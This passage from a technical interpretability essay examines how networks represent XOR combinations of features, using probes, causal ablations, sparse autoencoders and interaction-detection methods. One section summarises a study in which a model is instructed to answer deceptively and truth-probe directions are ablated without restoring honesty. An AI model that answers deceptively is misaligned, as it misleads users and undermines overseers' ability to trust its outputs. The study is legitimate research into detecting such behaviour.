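| trained without weight decay | 78% |
| trained with weight decay | 99% |

The effect of weight decay supports Shah's suggestion that a penalty on large weights makes useful features more salient.

The difference was also large in DINOv3, an image model. Probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in the trained model, and up to 66% in the model with random weights. The positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained model's activations, but only 2% in the model with random weights.

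A single yes-or-no feature can never explain more variance than the first principal component, so Kutluozen and colleagues divide each share of variance explained by the largest share possible for that number of features. They also warn that the method gives little weight to directions along which the activations vary little. A low share would show that an XOR does not dominate the activations, but the XOR could still be present.

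### What each account predicts

Researchers could use these measurements to compare the accounts on more than one pair of features. The table omits the salience account because it predicts only that r is usually shorter than p, which the other accounts also predict. The table splits the usefulness account into a version where the network computes only the combinations it needs and one where early layers compute many speculatively. "Stated" means a proponent or commenter has made the prediction, and "inferred" means it follows from the account but nobody seems to have stated it. An asterisk marks a prediction that several accounts in a row share.

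| | Tagging | Superposition | Usefulness: needed | Usefulness: speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XORs of two features | r shorter than p (stated)* | r shorter than p (stated)* | r usually shorter than p (stated)* | r shorter than p (inferred)* |
| XORs of three features | rare (inferred)* | fainter than for two (stated) | rare (stated)* | common if early layers also combine XORs (inferred) |
| XORs of four features | rare (inferred)* | fainter still (stated) | rare (stated)* | common if early layers also combine XORs (inferred) |
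| Early and late layers | r fades relative to p (inferred) | any layer with shared neurons adds to r (inferred) | XORs become easier to read with depth (stated) | early layers add most of r (stated) |
| Training checkpoints | r shrinks once the network learns to mark features (inferred) | r grows as p and q grow (inferred) | r grows when the XOR starts to improve predictions (inferred) | useless XORs disappear near perfect prediction (stated) |
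| Redundant inputs, compared with non-redundant ones | no effect (inferred)* | XORs easier to read (stated)* | no effect (inferred)* | XORs easier to read (inferred)* |
| XORs with a use | strong (stated)* | no prediction | strong (stated)* | later layers keep them (inferred) |
| XORs without a use | faint (stated)* | faint but readable (stated)* | absent (inferred) | faint but readable (stated)* |

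Finding another faint XOR of two arbitrary words would therefore add little evidence. Comparing layers should be more informative. A commenter on Marks's post predicted that XOR probes would perform steadily worse going back from the fourteenth layer, because the model would not yet have built a general representation. If early layers compute XORs speculatively, the probes should already work well there.

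XORs of three or four features would be a good test, but could require a lot of data. Suppose p is 10s long and each neuron receives 100 equally weighted features. By the earlier estimates for shared neurons, the interaction vector would then be about 0.1s long for three features and 0.008s for four. Under the same noise assumptions, the split-half method would need about 29,000 statements to detect the XOR of three features and more than four million for the XOR of four. If it didn't find them in a few thousand statements, that result would fit every account except the one where early layers also combine XORs.

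Comparing features that a network uses with features it doesn't use requires a way to measure use. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) measures it in small transformers by examining how training produced a feature. It repeats the training with the same random seed and data order, and adds up three kinds of influence on the feature's direction, which it calls direct, pre-cached and shared. Pre-cached influence comes from predictions of later tokens, so if it accounted for most of the growth of r, training would have strengthened the XOR because it helped with those predictions. Changing the XOR inside the trained network is a more direct test of whether the network uses it.

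## Causal tests and sparse autoencoders

Probes and group means do not show whether a network uses an XOR. To find out, researchers change the network's activations while it runs and observe the effect on its output.

### Removing a direction or replacing its value

The position of an activation vector h along a unit vector u is the dot product h · u. A removal test sets this position to the same value m on every input:

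h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

The rest of the vector stays the same, and the network continues from h′. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how a model commits to the language it writes in, uses the average position as m. A replacement test, or patch, takes m from another input. For example, a researcher could measure a negated statement's position along the direction for "contains *not*", move the plain statement to that position, and check whether the model continues as if the input were the negation.

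Any large enough change to the activations affects the output, so both tests need a control. *Steering the Language Axis* compares its changes with equally large changes in random directions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's answers influence its next answers, also checks whether a removal makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text and answering general-knowledge questions.

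Even with these controls, a patch can mislead by changing a model's behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally use, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out. Suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on a feature, but no later layer reads it. A second coordinate is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. If u points halfway between the two coordinate axes, patching (−1, 0) along u with the value from (+1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch moved the second coordinate, even though the model was not using the feature. An interaction vector estimated from group means largely avoids this problem, because a coordinate that never varies contributes nothing to r.

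### Removing the XOR but keeping the two features

To test an XOR, a researcher has to remove r and leave p and q intact. Removing the whole direction of r does this only if p and q are perpendicular to it. If p is 10s long, r is 3s long and the cosine between them is 0.3, the removal also takes out a part of p that is 3s long, as long as r itself. A cleaner method is to subtract each input's own interaction:

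h′ = h − ab r

Subtracting ab r from each activation leaves group means of m + a p + b q. The network can still distinguish a and b, but a linear probe for the XOR can't do better than OR, which matches XOR on three of the four combinations. Subtracting 2ab r instead reverses the sign of the XOR term. If the network uses the XOR, its output should then move towards what it would be for the opposite XOR value.

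Later layers could rebuild the XOR from p and q, so removing r at one layer may understate r's importance. The researcher can repeat the removal at several layers, as *Written Once, Read Differently* does for its own direction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds that the measured effect of a patch depends partly on the model's other activations, so the result for r may vary with the prompt.

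The accounts predict different results, which are inferences from the accounts and not published predictions unless the table says otherwise.

| Account | Effect of removing r, compared with an equally large random change |
|---|---|
| superposition | about the same |
| usefulness, needed combinations | larger when a prediction depends on the combination |
| usefulness, speculative combinations | about the same on ordinary text, but larger when the prompt teaches a rule that needs the combination (follows from Gwern's prediction) |
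| tagging | about the same for an unmarked XOR, larger for one that the network has marked as basic |

The test can therefore distinguish useful XORs from by-products, but it can't distinguish tagging from superposition. The random changes should follow the directions in which activations normally vary, because changes in most other directions may not affect later layers. Activation plateaus suggest that small changes have little effect on a model's output, so removing a faint XOR might have no visible effect even if the model uses it a little.

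### Combinations of months

No published experiment seems to have run this test on an XOR of two arbitrary features in a language model. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, with a task about months. They gave the model the dates of an event, such as January 13 to March 13, and asked it to complete an equally long period starting on May 13, for which the correct month is July.

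If the three months in the prompt are A, B and C, the model has to work out B − A and add it to C. In a year with only two months, B − A would be the XOR of A and B, and the answer would be the XOR of all three. The task therefore extends XOR to features with 12 values.

Arora and colleagues ran all 1,728 combinations of three months through Llama 3.1 8B. They split the activation at the last token into an average, a term for each month, an interaction for each pair and an interaction for all three. This is the same decomposition as m + a p + b q + ab r, with more values. They then subtracted only one interaction, at a single layer. Before any change, the model's top three predictions included the correct month for 85% of prompts with three different months.

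| Interaction removed | Does the task need it? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes, it carries B − A | largest fall at layers 15 to 17 |
| B and C | no | little |
| C and A | no | little |
| A, B and C | yes, it carries the answer | sharp fall after layer 17 |

Removing the interaction of A and B at layer 15 also prevented the three-way interaction from forming at its usual depth. Replacing the vector for one time difference with the vector for another shifted the model's predictions towards the corresponding month. The pattern was similar in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes.

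The interactions that the task did not need are more relevant to Marks's puzzle. They varied systematically with the difference between the two months, yet removing them had little effect. Similar but weaker interactions appeared when the prompt listed three months and asked for the second. We would expect this if models produce some combinations as a by-product.

However, the unused interactions were also shorter. In one set of prompts at layer 15, the interaction of A and B averaged about 3.3 units in length when the months differed, compared with 1.2 for B and C and 1.7 for C and A. The output may have changed less partly because less was removed. Months are also closely related to one another, unlike "Alice" and "not", and the model might use the comparison of B and C in other tasks.

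### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer?

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on most also drive a model's behaviour. The probe was Bürger and colleagues' truth direction t_G, so the study concerns a strong and useful XOR.

The model, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, was told to answer deceptively and then had to judge statements as true or false. The team took activations from layer 20 and decomposed them with a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions. They ranked these directions first by how closely each aligns with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 directions, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

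They then subtracted the contributions of different sets of directions. Removing directions that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers with 16 directions and 27% with 54. Directions that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and random ones 1%. A further comparison averaged five runs and used 16 directions per set, except in the last row:

| What the team removed | Answers flipped |
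|---|---|
| random directions | 0.8% |
| directions with the highest output sensitivity | 5.4% |
| directions most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| directions high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| directions chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| the whole truth direction t_G | 18.1% |

The truth direction affects the model's answers, but a direction's alignment with the probe is a poor measure of how much it contributes, partly because alignment ignores how active the direction is. When the team took activity into account, 16 directions had almost the same effect as the whole truth direction. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared directions changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and did not make the model more honest.

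For XORs in general, this means researchers can't tell from a probe's weights which parts of the model matter. The problem may be worse for logistic regression, which Marks used. When Tiwari and colleagues trained such a probe with different penalties on large weights, the 30 directions it relied on most changed almost completely, while its training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.

The study does not show that the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is unused, because showing this would require removing that XOR's own interaction vector. It also covers mainly one model, one layer and one task.

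*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found a sharper separation in Gemma 2 2B. Removing features that contributed only to a toxicity probe lowered the probe's score by 60% without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed that token on every prompt and barely affected the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token on 25% of prompts. The experiment measured only the next token, so the toxicity features could still affect later tokens.

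### How sparse autoencoders treat combinations

Both studies break activations down into learned directions, so their results depend on whether those directions are sensible units. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The vectors d₁, d₂ and so on are the entries of its dictionary, each of length 1, and c is a constant. The numbers z₁, z₂ and so on are never negative, and most are zero on any given input. In one common design, training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus λ times the sum of the z's, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

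This penalty can favour combinations over basic features. Suppose every picture shows a red or blue square or circle, and the network represents it in two dimensions. Red points right and blue left, while square points up and circle down. A red square is then at (1, 1). A dictionary with four entries can describe all the pictures in either of two ways:

| | Entries for red, blue, square and circle | Entries for the four combinations |
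|---|---|---|
| error | 0 | 0 |
| active entries per picture | 2 | 1 |
| sum of the z's | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Using entries for combinations reduces the penalty by 29% without reducing accuracy, but only if there are enough entries. Five colours and three shapes need eight basic entries, but 15 entries for their combinations. Three properties with ten values each need 30 basic entries, but 1,000 for their combinations.

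A sparse autoencoder is less likely to learn a separate entry for XOR. Suppose features a and b are each independently present on 10% of inputs. Relative to the activation when neither is present, the mean activation is 2(p − r) when only a is present, 2(q − r) when only b is present, and 2p + 2q when both are. An autoencoder with entries for a and b can reproduce all three means by adding an entry for either AND, along r, or XOR. The AND entry would be active on 1% of inputs and the XOR entry on 18%, so the sparsity penalty favours AND.

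It could also add neither. The approximation would then be wrong by 4r when both features are present, which would add 0.16|r|² to the average squared error. If r is 3s long, that is about 1.4s², compared with 5,120s² of noise in a model like Llama 2 13B. A faint XOR would therefore probably end up in the autoencoder's error even if a probe could read it almost perfectly. Claflin looks for this kind of remainder with a second network that predicts an autoencoder's errors from products of features.

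### Composed features in a toy model

In 2024, researchers trained autoencoders on a toy network with two pairs of features, much like the colours and shapes above. Every input contained one feature from each pair. When both features always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned combinations, and only one of the five runs the researchers examined in detail found even one basic feature. When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the combinations more cleanly.

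The second result is surprising because a red square no longer always lies on the diagonal. A calculation separate from the experiment suggests why. If the colour has strength α and the shape has strength β, the total activation is α + β for the basic entries and √2 times the larger strength for the combinations. With strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these totals average 1 and 0.94, so the combinations still have a small advantage.

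That advantage disappears once about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. In a further experiment the share was 75%, which by the same calculation gives the basic entries a clearly lower penalty (0.63 against 0.77). The autoencoders still did not find them reliably, so the training process, as well as the penalty, seems to have contributed to the failure.

One commenter, Shehper, argued that learning the combinations could count as a success, because the autoencoder receives only the activations, which contain no trace of the features the researchers had in mind. This is convincing when the strengths are equal, because the inputs then lie on two diagonal lines and "red square" is as good a unit as "red". It is less convincing when the strengths vary independently. The inputs then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original directions, so the data do contain a trace of the basic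 features, but the sparsity penalty doesn't favor using it.

### Feature absorption and its remedies

A related problem, called feature absorption, arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. If the entry for "short" includes the direction for "starts with S", the autoencoder can leave its general S entry inactive for that word and use one fewer active entry. The S entry then seems to detect words that start with S, but with unexplained exceptions. *AbsTopK* (2025) attributes feature absorption to the pressure for sparsity.

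Researchers measure absorption by training a probe for each first letter and finding the autoencoder's main entries for that letter. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed if all the main entries are inactive and another entry supplies at least 40% of the probe's signal.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the term for merging in the other direction, where "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into "fruit". Suppose k specific features are active at once and each would leave a squared error of α² if the autoencoder described it only by the shared direction. With a penalty of λ per active entry, the specific entries cost λk and the shared one costs λ + α²k. Merging is therefore cheaper when

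λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active features and about 0.28 with ten. The threshold predicted the change from separate to merged entries to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings tested. A stronger sparsity penalty is therefore not a reliable way to get more basic features.

Several newer methods change how the autoencoder learns its dictionary. OrtSAE (2025) penalises entries that point in similar directions. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second, smaller autoencoder on the entries of the first and penalises entries that the second can rebuild from a few shared parts. *C²R* (2026) reports less absorption and less overlap between entries than earlier designs, although its entries overlapped only marginally less than OrtSAE's.

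Penalising overlap between feature directions does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will learn the basic features. In the example with colours and shapes, the directions of the four combinations are at right angles or opposite to one another, like those of the four basic features, so the penalty doesn't favour either set. Neither of the two penalties tested in the 2024 experiments helped. Such penalties may work better in many dimensions, where "red square" and "red circle" would have overlapping directions.

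### Can an autoencoder list the basic features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that sparsity can distinguish individual features from combinations. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" feature directions, and that the features occur in all possible combinations and with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that any dictionary that is smaller than the atomic one and describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active entries. Similarly, someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might coin the word "sidewalktree", but that word would make it harder to describe a tree that appears alone.

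The theory predicts that larger autoencoders keep the most common features that smaller ones found. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with about 4,000 dictionary entries had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Some general features disappeared in larger autoencoders and returned in still larger ones. This suggests that some failures come from using an autoencoder of the wrong size.

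The result is encouraging, but a stable feature may not be basic. The proof does not apply to the toy network, where every input has exactly two features and some combinations never occur. The theory also classifies features by whether they have a direction, not by how the network computed them, so a conjunction such as "Michael Jordan" could have its own stable entry.

A sparse autoencoder can supply candidates for the list of basic features that Marks hoped for, but the features it finds can't serve as that list. They may merge basic features or include derived ones, and the autoencoder can miss combinations that a probe can easily detect. Researchers would still have to change each candidate inside the network and see how later layers respond.

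### Looking for interactions directly

Another approach is to look for the interactions themselves. This is easiest in a network with bilinear layers, whose neurons multiply two linear readings of the input. If one reading is a and the other is b, the neuron outputs ab, which is the XOR up to negation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show how to find such products from the weights alone. For any output direction, the layer computes

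λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Here x is the layer's input, and the weights determine the patterns v₁, v₂, … and their strengths λ₁, λ₂, …. If two features f₁ and f₂ are each either 0 or 1, the pattern (1, −1) gives (f₁ − f₂)², which equals their XOR.

In a small language model, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token when the current token is a negation such as "not". This is a useful XOR of the kind Shah had suggested for negation. However, the method needs bilinear layers, which perform slightly worse than the gated layers common in current language models. It also shows what a layer computes, but not whether later layers use the result.

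Interactions in a model's output are evidence of use. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, hide different sets of words from a model and record how its output changes. For two words, coded +1 when visible and −1 when hidden, the output is

F₀ + F₁a + F₂b + F₁₂ab

This is the formula for the group means again, with numbers instead of vectors. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" together make a compliment. If a model rated the sentence +1 with both words or neither, and −1 with only one, F₁ and F₂ would be zero and F₁₂ would be 1.

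A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 possible sets of words to hide, too many to test, so SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It finds these interactions with methods from error-correcting codes. On long inputs, it predicted the output up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each word separately. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. They also checked some of its interactions against human annotations that mark important passages but not how those passages combine.

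*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the model by keeping or removing sets of autoencoder features and testing whether their joint effect on the output equals the sum of their separate effects.

The same measurement could make the removal test for XORs more specific. A researcher would choose an output, such as the model's preference for "yes" over "no", and estimate F₁₂ for "Alice" and "not". They would then subtract ab r at one layer and estimate F₁₂ again. If F₁₂ fell towards zero while F₁ and F₂ stayed the same, the model would be using that interaction vector to combine the two words. If F₁₂ was close to zero before the subtraction, the model would not be using the XOR for that output, even if a probe could read the XOR accurately.
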